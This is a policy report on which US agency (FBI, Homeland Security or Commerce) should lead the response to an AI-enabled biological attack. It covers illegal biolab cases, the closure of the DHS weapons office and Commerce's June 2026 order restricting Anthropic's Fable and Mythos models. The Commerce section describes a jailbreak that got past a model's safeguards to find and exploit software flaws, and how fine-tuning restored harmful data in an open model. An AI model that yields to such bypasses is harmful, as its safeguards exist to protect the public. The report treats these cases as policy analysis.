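In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found laboratory equipment, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some with labels such as "HIV". She reported it to the county and the FBI. According to local officials cited in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, the FBI told her about two months later that it had closed its inquiry because it believed the property held no weapons of mass destruction. The FBI still stayed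 in contact with the local officials.

The CDC did little more. Local officials told the committee that the CDC refused to take their call and later refused to test any samples, even though they offered to pay. The CDC identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents, apparently by reading labels, and found no evidence of select agents. Fresno County supervisor Nathan Magsig said "We were told to figure it out" in a newspaper article posted on Rep. Costa's website.

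The FDA led the investigation behind the federal case against the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, for selling fake and faulty COVID-19 tests. Federal agents arrested him in October 2023. In 2026 a jury convicted him on 12 counts of fraud, distributing defective or mislabeled medical devices and lying to the FDA, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*. None of the counts was a biological weapons charge, and his lawyer has denied that Zhu ran an illicit biolab.

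The FBI may have been right about Reedley. The House committee itself thought that the labeled pathogens, apart from a possible Ebola sample, did not fit a bioweapons program. But nobody tested the vials, so their actual contents are unknown.

The FBI was much more active in the second case. In January 2026 it alerted the Southern Nevada Counter-Terrorism Center to two Las Vegas homes linked to the same people, and a joint search followed on January 31. The center's briefing, *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (SNCTC, 2026), reports that an FBI team recovered 1,266 samples. Scientists tested 15 of them and found influenza A and B. Las Vegas police then asked for the material back so that more testing could begin. In March the FBI said that many items had degraded too badly for anyone to identify their contents, according to Howell's *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (2026).

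Someone had moved the material into one of the homes in late 2023. It apparently stayed there for two years while federal prosecutors pursued Zhu for fraud. Investigators learned of it from a person who had worked in the house. Howell suggests the two laboratories could have been testing grounds for AI-enabled weapons, but she accepts that Zhu may just be an opportunistic criminal. There is no public evidence that either laboratory used an AI model.

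These cases show that the FBI's interest depends heavily on signs of a weapon or a plan to use one, which weakens its claim to lead. Without those signs, a dangerous site can end up with agencies that also have reasons not to act. In the example case, the chat record would supply them. A chat record would be less help after an accident in which a careless hobbyist had followed a model's guidance.

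### What a criminal case leaves undone

Prosecutions are slow. The Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026) quotes the FBI's local head in Las Vegas as saying "our process relies on being slow and methodical". The judge in Zhu's case had postponed sentencing again by late October 2026, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). That care makes sense when someone could go to prison for life, but an AI model with a dangerous flaw could answer millions more questions before a verdict.

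Prosecutions are also secret at the stage when other agencies most need information. Judges often seal warrants, and federal rules restrict what prosecutors can reveal about a grand jury's work. Exceptions for terrorist threats could allow the FBI to warn health officials about a second device. The FBI would have less reason to give full transcripts to CAISI at the Commerce Department, or to rival developers checking their own products for the same flaw.

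A trial might not establish how much the model helped. Section 175 makes it a crime to knowingly have a pathogen for use as a weapon, and the suspect would be just as guilty if all the chatbot's advice was useless. Prosecutors would have little reason to spend months measuring how much the model helped unless they were considering charges against the developer or the defense raised the issue.

The FBI also cannot write rules for laboratories or AI companies. After the two laboratory discoveries, *Rep. Kiley Urges House Leadership to Advance Bipartisan Bill*, from Kiley's office, called for stronger federal oversight of laboratories. According to Howell, the bill would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories and set up a public health team to respond to suspicious ones. The FBI would remain an investigator.

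Supporters of an FBI lead can fairly reply that catching attackers is a form of prevention. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to identify an attacker as a deterrent in its own right. This is a good reason to give the FBI the operational lead, but it doesn't strengthen the bureau's case for the regulatory lead.

### When the developer is a witness and when it is a target

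In most cases the developer would be a witness. Its staff would authenticate the chat records, explain how the model worked and say whether any safeguards had been triggered. The FBI would need this help, especially in the first few days.

Making a powerful model available, even carelessly, is not a crime under the weapons laws, because they generally require knowledge or intent. The closest fit may be section 842(p), which makes it a crime to give someone information on making or using a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence. The law on material support for terrorism has a similar knowledge requirement. A model is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to show that the company's employees had that knowledge. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's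 benefit.

The company would therefore go from witness to target if, for example, an employee had read the conversations, understood the plan and kept helping the user. The same would be true if executives had deleted records after learning of the investigation, or lied to the FBI about what their safety systems had flagged. Deleting records and lying would be easier to prove, since prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the company knew about the attack in advance. An automated warning that nobody read would be weak evidence of knowledge, though it could matter a great deal in a civil lawsuit.

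If suspicion fell on the developer, the FBI would need help from a company it was investigating. Once the company's lawyers thought charges were possible, they would tell employees to say less, just when investigators needed them to explain the model. A corporation has no Fifth Amendment right to withhold its records, but its employees can refuse to incriminate themselves. The FBI faced a similar problem in the anthrax case, where Ivins helped investigators as an expert before he became the main suspect.

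Charging the developer would also be the closest the Justice Department could come to regulation. Companies often settle criminal cases by accepting conditions, which can include new safety procedures and an outside monitor. But those conditions would bind only that company, not its competitors.

### The FBI's first weeks in the example case

The FBI would first try to find out whether the suspect had worked alone and whether any material was missing. Agents would search his home and computer, and the local WMD coordinator would bring in the health department and the CDC. Within hours, the FBI would ask the AI developer to preserve the suspect's account data and, if anyone might still be in danger, to disclose it on an emergency basis. Agents would then seek a warrant for the full account, in case he had deleted conversations from his own machine.

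Investigators would first read the suspect's chats with the model for names, places, purchases and dates. If people were ill, investigators would immediately give health officials any information about the pathogen or where the suspect had released it. Assessing the quality of the model's advice could wait a few days, and the FBI would probably need outside scientists to do it.

Prosecutors could charge the suspect almost immediately with a criminal complaint, and would normally have 30 days from the arrest to obtain an indictment. The affidavit supporting the complaint might be the first public account of the model's responses to him. The FBI would choose excerpts to establish probable cause, so the affidavit would probably feature his most incriminating questions and omit many of the model's refusals.

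## The case for Homeland Security

Responding to an AI-enabled attack would require doctors, detectives and software engineers, who work for different agencies under different laws. HHS and the FBI each have a strong claim to only one part of that work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can argue that Congress created it to bring these kinds of work together. It opened in 2003, combining 22 agencies and offices after the September 11 attacks exposed how badly the government shared information. HSPD-5 makes its Secretary the coordinator of federal resources after a terrorist attack.

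No one seems to have made this argument in public for an AI-enabled incident, but it can be made from what the department already does. Homeland Security is the only department with a disaster agency that has money and regional staff, a cybersecurity agency that deals with technology companies, and scientists who work on detecting pathogens in the air. A coordinator from outside HHS and the FBI would also have less reason to favor either patient care or evidence collection.

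### What FEMA can supply

FEMA's main strengths are money and logistics. Staff in its ten regional offices work with state emergency managers all year, so they already know whom to call. After an attack with many casualties, FEMA could move supplies, set up temporary treatment sites and reimburse states for overtime and protective equipment.

FEMA's disaster funding is far larger than anything HHS has for response. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, the explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 funding law, provides $26.4 billion for FEMA's Disaster Relief Fund. For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended $28.4 billion for major disaster response and recovery.

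FEMA generally needs a presidential declaration before it can spend that money, and a biological attack doesn't fit easily within the Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster, which covers natural catastrophes and, whatever the cause, fires, floods and explosions. The quiet release of a pathogen is none of these. The President could instead declare an "emergency", which covers almost any occasion when states need federal help to save lives. Spending on a single emergency is capped at $5 million unless the President finds that more is necessary, but that amount would cover much of the response to a small attack.

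FEMA's help is less certain to arrive on time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's document includes a complaint that the government withheld preparedness grants until the last week of fiscal 2025, and that states still could not use the money nearly four months later. Those grants help prepare the local agencies that would respond first. Congress added $35.8 million to restore FEMA positions cut in 2025, and told the agency not to eliminate or reorganize itself without an act of Congress.

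### CISA and the technology companies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. Since 2021 it has run a group in which government and company security teams share warnings. In 2024 it held two exercises with AI companies on handling a security incident in an AI system, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information during such an incident. The exercises may be the closest the government has publicly come to rehearsing an emergency with model developers.

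Those exercises rehearsed a different kind of emergency, though. CISA mostly knows the people who secure a company's servers. After a biological attack, investigators would want to talk to the people who test the model's answers about pathogens, and they are more likely to know CAISI. CISA also depends mainly on voluntary cooperation and has no general power to make a developer hand over conversations or withdraw a model.

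Homeland Security used to have a more senior channel to AI companies. In 2024 it set up an AI safety and security board whose members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this board, in January 2025.

CISA then lost roughly a third of its staff that year. Congress has since provided $20 million for hiring and told the agency to keep at least ten regional offices, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. It also asked for a briefing on "AI emergency preparedness" for infrastructure operators that use AI in their own work, which has more to do with a failure at a power company than with a poisoning by someone who consulted a chatbot. A June 2026 executive order gives CISA another role in federal work on AI, and some members of Congress want to give it duties in biotechnology.

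### Biological detection

Homeland Security's best-known biological program is BioWatch, which has collected air samples in major US cities since 2003. Workers take filters from the samplers to laboratories, so a result can come more than a day after a release. That could still come before the first diagnosis, and for a disease such as anthrax, starting antibiotics a day earlier could save many lives.

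BioWatch works best against a large outdoor release of a pathogen on its list. It would probably miss contaminated food or a small release inside an office. GAO also found that the program did not monitor for all the airborne agents it should have covered, as Gilmer reported in *DHS Revamps Health Office as Lawmakers Plan Broader Overhaul*.

The department's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, is trying to develop better biosurveillance technology. Its officials described biosurveillance as one of the directorate's top three priorities and promised major spending, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). The directorate tests sensors in the New York subway, where a single site may have about 16 detection technologies, and it may expand testing to Austin, Miami and Seattle. It has also offered a prize for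 AI methods of identifying biological threats. The department had earlier asked for ideas for systems that would look for unusual patterns across transport, border, supply-chain and farming data, according to FedScoop's *DHS seeks information on AI-powered biosurveillance*.

Most of this is still research. Congress wanted a funding plan for the next generation of biosurveillance within 90 days of the 2026 law, and in September the officials were still talking about hiring people to start the work. The directorate's forensic role is more useful today. The directorate has long run a laboratory at Fort Detrick that analyzes biological evidence for the FBI, so federal agents would probably rely on Homeland Security scientists even if the department did not help lead the response.

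The Office of Health Security, under the department's chief medical officer, advises on health threats to the country and the department's workforce. One of its advisers, Ashley Grant, told lawmakers in 2026 that AI and biotechnology had made it easier to develop agents that could devastate crops and livestock, according to FedScoop. But the office is small, and Congress's instructions for its 2026 funding concern child well-being specialists and employees' mental health. The office could advise the Secretary during an attack but could not replace the CDC.

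### The weapons office and its AI report

Until 2026 Homeland Security also had an office for this kind of threat, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD). The department created it in late 2017 by combining its nuclear detection office with most of its health office. In December 2018 Congress authorized it in law for five years, with an assistant secretary in charge.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and how AI might help to counter them. The task went to the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD). The assessment also had to identify which types of model posed the most risk and recommend how the government should oversee them. The department had to consult the Energy Department,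 the White House science office, AI companies and outside model evaluators.

The resulting report, dated April 2024 and published that June, was cautious about the immediate danger. It concluded that AI could, over time, change how people carry out CBRN attacks, how many people can attempt them, and how likely they are to succeed. It also found gaps in biological and chemical security rules that wider use of AI could make more dangerous, through accidents as well as attacks. Its recommendations mostly involved cooperation: shared guidelines for testing and releasing models, protection for sensitive scientific data, and regular contact between government, developers and researchers.

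This is the best evidence for Homeland Security's case on AI. Two years before the break-up, the department had a team that understood weapons, had studied AI misuse and had talked to the companies. But the report was a policy assessment and gave the department no new power over developers or laboratories. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025.

### How the office closed

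After CWMD's five-year authorization ended in 2023, Congress kept it open with short extensions. The Trump administration proposed dismantling the office in its fiscal 2026 budget request. A House bill to extend the authorization was introduced on February 11 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 7512 (119th)*, 2026) and went to committee. On April 30, the President signed the funding law that allowed the break-up.

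For years Congress had barred the department from spending money on reorganizing itself under section 872 of the Homeland Security Act. Section 513 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–86* (2026) makes an exception that lets the Secretary move CWMD's functions to other parts of the department, as long as the moves match a table in the explanatory statement. Congress also stopped giving the office its own appropriation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026), the administration proposed dismantling the office, "and Congress agreed".

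The statute confirms the break-up but doesn't repeal the law that created the office. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) wrote in May that the office no longer existed and that Congress still needed to rewrite its founding statute. Section 872 lets a Secretary reassign functions but not abolish an office required by statute, which probably explains the careful wording.

The table in the statement accounts for about $375 million. Grouped by new home, the money went as follows.

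| New home | Main functions moved | Fiscal 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | Biological Support Program, training and exercises, grants to help cities detect radiological weapons, operational support | 216.7 |
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk assessment and detection planning, National Biosurveillance Integration Center | 57.2 |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, detector development, technical forensics | 54.4 |
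| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation scanners at ports and borders | 42.1 |
| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard, Secret Service | Portable and handheld detectors | 4.6 |

FEMA received more than half the money, including $83.7 million for the Biological Support Program, which appears to be BioWatch's funding. The National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which combines information from several agencies to spot outbreaks early, went to the Secretary's office.

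The employees are harder to trace. CWMD had more than 200 in 2022, according to Gilmer. Only the training staff's move is publicly documented. Coyle reports that their former program manager wrote on LinkedIn that they had gone to FEMA. It is unclear where the people who worked on the AI report are now. The table has no separate line for AI, but the work would most naturally belong with risk assessment, which went to the department's policy office.

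Congress told the Secretary to appoint a senior career-level coordinator for the whole subject and to explain within 90 days how the department would avoid any "degradation" of CWMD's work. The department may soon reorganize again. The administration's 2027 request would merge its management and intelligence functions into the Secretary's office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*.

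### Was closing it a mistake?

There was a respectable case for closing CWMD. Gilmer reported that the office had suffered from low morale and doubts about its main programs since it began. In 2022 the department moved the chief medical officer from CWMD to the new Office of Health Security. Many of CWMD's remaining programs bought equipment or training that other agencies used. Coyle thought it sensible to give border officers responsibility for border radiation scanners and to give FEMA the training, since FEMA already ran much of the department's training.

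The CWMD office had trouble well before anyone proposed abolishing it. During President Trump's first term, leaders of both parties on the House and Senate homeland security committees asked why the department had reportedly scaled back programs against weapons of mass destruction. In their letter, which appears in HSToday's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*, they also raised the concern that CWMD might be struggling with its mission. Critics could fairly say that having a separate office had not protected those programs.

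Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who ran CWMD from 2023 to 2025, argued in The Hill against closing the office (*The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*). She pointed out that it cost less than 1 percent of the department's budget and that no single state could prepare alone for a biological or radiological attack. She also said her staff had studied how AI could eventually make complex weapons easier to develop.

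Her best argument was about relationships. Officials in Seattle told her that BioWatch committees were the only place where the city's public health and public safety leaders met regularly. For the Indianapolis 500, the office helped bring in trained teams from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida. These contacts are easy to lose in a reorganization because they aren't recorded the way equipment and grants are.

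In the usual account, the first COVID-19 case detected in the United States was a patient north of Seattle who went to a clinic in January 2020, and the CDC confirmed the infection from his sample. Callahan therefore went too far when she credited the Seattle group with the first detection. The group may have helped officials act quickly, which is a smaller achievement.

Moving the scanners and training was probably harmless and may even have helped. But the department lost an assistant secretary with a dedicated staff, who could have gone to the Secretary on the first day of an AI-enabled incident and offered to handle the AI question. A coordinator with less rank now has to assemble that help from several parts of the department. Coyle makes a similar point about the office's influence in general.

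### When FEMA took over the COVID-19 response

The strongest precedent for Homeland Security leading the response is the role its disaster agency, FEMA, played in COVID-19. HHS led the federal response at first, with FEMA in support. On March 13, 2020, President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act. Six days later, FEMA took over the operational lead on instructions from the White House Coronavirus Task Force.

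Coordination moved from HHS to FEMA's national response center, where the FEMA administrator worked alongside the head of ASPR and a CDC official, but HHS kept its responsibility for medicine and public health. FEMA's regional offices handled more of the states' requests, and new task forces worked on problems such as testing sites and medical supplies. In one project, the government paid to fly masks, gloves and gowns from overseas factories. Private distributors sold much of the cargo to their usual customers and sent a share to the worst-hit areas.

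FEMA was a reasonable choice because the country was short of many supplies, and HHS had never run a supply operation on that scale. But the two agencies had not properly prepared for the handover. A 2019 HHS exercise on pandemic influenza had exposed confusion about how they would share the lead.

In September 2020, well after FEMA took over, GAO reported persistent shortages of protective equipment and testing supplies. Some of the work was moving back to HHS by then, and GAO recommended that the agencies write down who would be responsible for each part of it and help states track their orders. HHS and Homeland Security disagreed with the recommendations, partly because they thought existing work dealt with the problems. The next year, Homeland Security's inspector general found that FEMA had lacked reliable data for deciding where supplies should go.

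The episode shows that a president can move the operational lead within days without a new statute, but not that doing so solves the underlying problem. It also fits poorly with Homeland Security's broadest claim, because the Secretary did not take charge by invoking HSPD-5. The White House gave FEMA the lead, and only once the crisis had become a problem of supplies in every state.

### Can Homeland Security still lead?

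The Department of Homeland Security could still lead coordination of a large incident. FEMA has the money, the regional offices and the experience from 2020, none of which depended on CWMD. If an attack caused casualties in several states, the President might well choose FEMA again, provided it still had enough staff.

The claim is much weaker for a smaller incident. The department would depend on the FBI for evidence, on HHS for medicine and on CAISI or the developer for an explanation of the model. Two or three agencies can often coordinate by talking to each other, and the FBI already has a crisis group for this. Supporters could say that a coordinator is supposed to depend on others, but putting Homeland Security above these agencies would add a layer without adding much expertise, especially now that the office with the most relevant expertise is gone.

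Homeland Security has an even weaker claim to the regulatory lead. It does not regulate pathogens in laboratories or the release of AI models. It once ran a comparable program for dangerous chemicals that required about 3,200 high-risk sites to submit security plans and accept inspections. Congress let that program lapse in July 2023 after a senator blocked its renewal, with no finding that the threat had passed. The department therefore has experience writing security rules for private companies, but it can no longer enforce those rules.

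### What Homeland Security would do in the example case

If police stopped the attack before anyone was exposed, Homeland Security would support the FBI. Scientists at Fort Detrick might analyze the seized material, and customs officers could check whether the suspect had imported equipment. The department's intelligence staff could warn state and local police about the method, leaving out details that would help an imitator. FEMA would do little beyond providing an adviser to the FBI's crisis group.

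If an attack sickened only a few people, local hospitals could probably manage with help from HHS, and the governor might not need disaster money. FEMA would become important if decontamination closed a large building for weeks, if frightened people overwhelmed clinics across the state, or if there were a second attack elsewhere.

On the first day, CISA could find the right contact at the model's developer if the FBI did not already have one. With the FBI's agreement, it could also warn other AI companies to look for users asking similar questions. The warning would need enough detail for the companies to search their records, but not enough to reveal the method. The companies could decide whether to act on it.

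## The case for the Commerce Department

After an attack, someone would need to find out whether the suspect's AI model was still giving other people the same help and, if so, get the company to stop it. Commerce has the best record on both tasks. It is the only federal department that has both tested new AI models before their public release, which it still does, and forced models off the market. In June 2026, it forced off two of the most capable ones.

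Nobody seems to have argued publicly that the Commerce Department should lead the response to an AI-enabled biological attack, so the case for it has to come from what two of its offices have done. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but cannot order a company to do anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can issue orders backed by criminal penalties but relies on others for technical assessments.

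### How CAISI gets access to models

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later tested some of their models jointly with its British counterpart. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. He presented the change as a move away from regulation, but the testing continued. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

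In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI can evaluate their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The developers may also supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed.

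Versions of a model without safeguards are especially useful in biology. A public chatbot refuses many dangerous questions, so testing it mainly shows how well the refusals work. Testing a version without safeguards shows what information someone could get by bypassing them. Investigators would want to know both, because a suspect might have bypassed the safeguards or never triggered them.

CAISI can also test some models without an agreement. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run a copy. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that CAISI compared the model with others on nine public benchmarks and one internal test. The benchmarks covered subjects such as coding, mathematics and the natural sciences, which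 is quite different from measuring how much a model could help someone make a weapon.

### CAISI's biological role

CAISI's biological work has had White House backing since July 2025, when the administration published its AI Action Plan. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, sets out the plan's main biosecurity tasks:

- Institutions that receive federal research money should have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with real enforcement in place of voluntary attestation.
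- The White House science office should bring government and industry together to find a way for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers.
- CAISI should build and update tests for national security risks, including biological ones, with national security agencies and research institutions.
- CAISI should lead the evaluation of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, with help from agencies that understand biological risks.

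The last two tasks give Commerce a direct role in judging what a model can do with biology. NIST also has duties under the November 2026 policy on synthesis screening, which means checking DNA and RNA orders for signs of danger.

Hopkins wanted CAISI to concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic. She argued that testing for every possible biological harm would cost too much and that the big developers already run many such tests. Her advice is sensible for a small office, but it could leave CAISI less prepared for the example case. Testing whether a model could help cause a pandemic might provide little evidence about whether it helped one man plan a small attack with a familiar pathogen.

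CAISI can borrow experts through a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which Commerce created in November 2024. Its members work on cyber, biological and chemical risks and come from agencies including Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, TRAINS is designed for rapid response, unlike other NIST groups.

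TRAINS is a good answer to the complaint that a standards laboratory knows little about weapons. Its members include the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have long studied biological threats, and the National Institutes of Health, which employs many of the government's disease researchers. But the published list of members does not mention the FBI, which would hold the suspect's chat record. TRAINS and the FBI would need to agree on how to share that record, preferably before an attack.

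### CAISI's money, staff and powers

CAISI is small for the job. Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish CAISI's predecessor in fiscal year 2024, about a third of what ASPR has this year for preparedness and emergency operations alone. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warned that the administration's proposed cuts to NIST and CAISI threatened expertise that its AI plan depended on. It is unclear how many people now work at CAISI, or how many of them are biologists. TRAINS could lend some biologists, though their own agencies might need them during an attack.

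CAISI also has no enforcement power. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot fine them, demand their records or delay a release. If CAISI found that a model gave dangerous biological advice, it could tell the developer and other agencies, but the developer would decide what to do unless another part of government could compel it to act.

### The letter that shut down two models

BIS showed in June 2026 that it could compel a developer, at least temporarily. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners that defend computer networks. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. Those safeguards restricted questions about sensitive biological capabilities and about hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

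The government was concerned about hacking. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the administration's and Anthropic's versions of events, which differ on how serious the problem was and what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

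Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license for something the general rules had allowed. These letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

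Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep American products away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

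The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents were exempt. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, and Americans lost Fable too. Some of Anthropic's own employees were foreign nationals and would have lost access anyway.

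### Anthropic's objections and the terms for lifting the order

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. It argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

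Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable systems. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also pressed Lutnick, sending him twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what tests Commerce had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Five days later, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

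On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

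CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had just treated as inadequate.

The terms were loose. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments by Anthropic in Lutnick's letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, but Lutnick set no criteria for that decision and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

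Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

This episode is the best evidence for Commerce. CAISI had depended on cooperation for two years, and one letter from Lutnick produced a new safeguard and closer cooperation in 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and pointed to CAISI. A department that can test a model and restrict it would be valuable after an attack, provided it does the testing first.

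### Would the same order work after a biological attack?

In one respect, Commerce might have firmer legal ground in a biological case than it had in June, when Lutnick relied on a military intelligence rule that applied much less naturally. BIS already restricts exports of dangerous pathogens, some laboratory equipment and the technology for producing them. It can also require a license for exports that might help someone make biological weapons, and "is informed" letters usually concern weapons of mass destruction.

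Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that export rules define technology broadly enough to cover a model's answer if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified the controlled items that Fable could help someone develop. After a biological attack, BIS could probably name a pathogen on its list. But the rules generally exclude published information, and chatbots learned much of their biology from published science.

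The bigger difficulty is that an attacker inside the United States might be an American. BIS could not use its export powers to forbid a US citizen in Ohio from asking a California company's chatbot a question, because nothing leaves the country and no foreigner receives anything. The June order stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users.

That accident may not happen again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find out which of their users were foreign nationals and to prepare access controls. If AI developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off a doctor in Canada while an American planning an attack kept his account. Better compliance would therefore make export controls less useful against a domestic threat.

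BIS might still get what it wants by threatening an order. A developer whose product had just appeared in a terrorism case would be under great pressure to cooperate, and might suspend the model before anyone asked. BIS would be relying more on influence than on legal authority, and that influence would be strongest over large American companies with reputations to protect.

An open-weight model would be even harder to control. Export rules exempt software published for anyone to use, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. This exemption would apply much more clearly to weights that anyone could download than to a model whose weights never left the company's control. The essay suggests that even Anthropic, whose model was of the second kind, might have claimed it, but that argument seems weak. Even if Congress removed the exemption, BIS could not retrieve copies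 people had already downloaded.

Safeguards also become less dependable once users have the weights. CSIS cites Evo, a model trained on genetic data. Its developers left out harmful viral data, but users put it back through further training. And some popular models come from Chinese companies, which have much less reason than Anthropic to negotiate with Lutnick.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home. They were writing about competition between countries, but their argument is even stronger for a domestic attack, in which the user, the AI company and the victims might all be American.

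### What Executive Order 14409 covers

Ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which seemed to signal a gentler approach. The order creates a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

The order gives Commerce a minor role. Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's CISA must develop a classified test and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it. The three agencies only have to consult Commerce, through NIST, although the National Law Review notes that NIST has traditionally handled AI benchmarks for the government.

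Participating developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. According to Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, the shorter period was a compromise between officials worried about national security and those who opposed regulation.

The test measures only cyber capability because the danger of hacking prompted the order. In April, Anthropic had given a limited group of organizations an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The order does not mention biology, so a model could give better advice about pathogens than any other and still not qualify as a covered frontier model.

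The newest process gives the main decision to the NSA, which weakens Commerce's claim to be the government's main contact for AI developers. But it leaves biological testing with CAISI, where the AI Action Plan put it. The NSA would have little reason to take over that work and has no obvious expertise in it.

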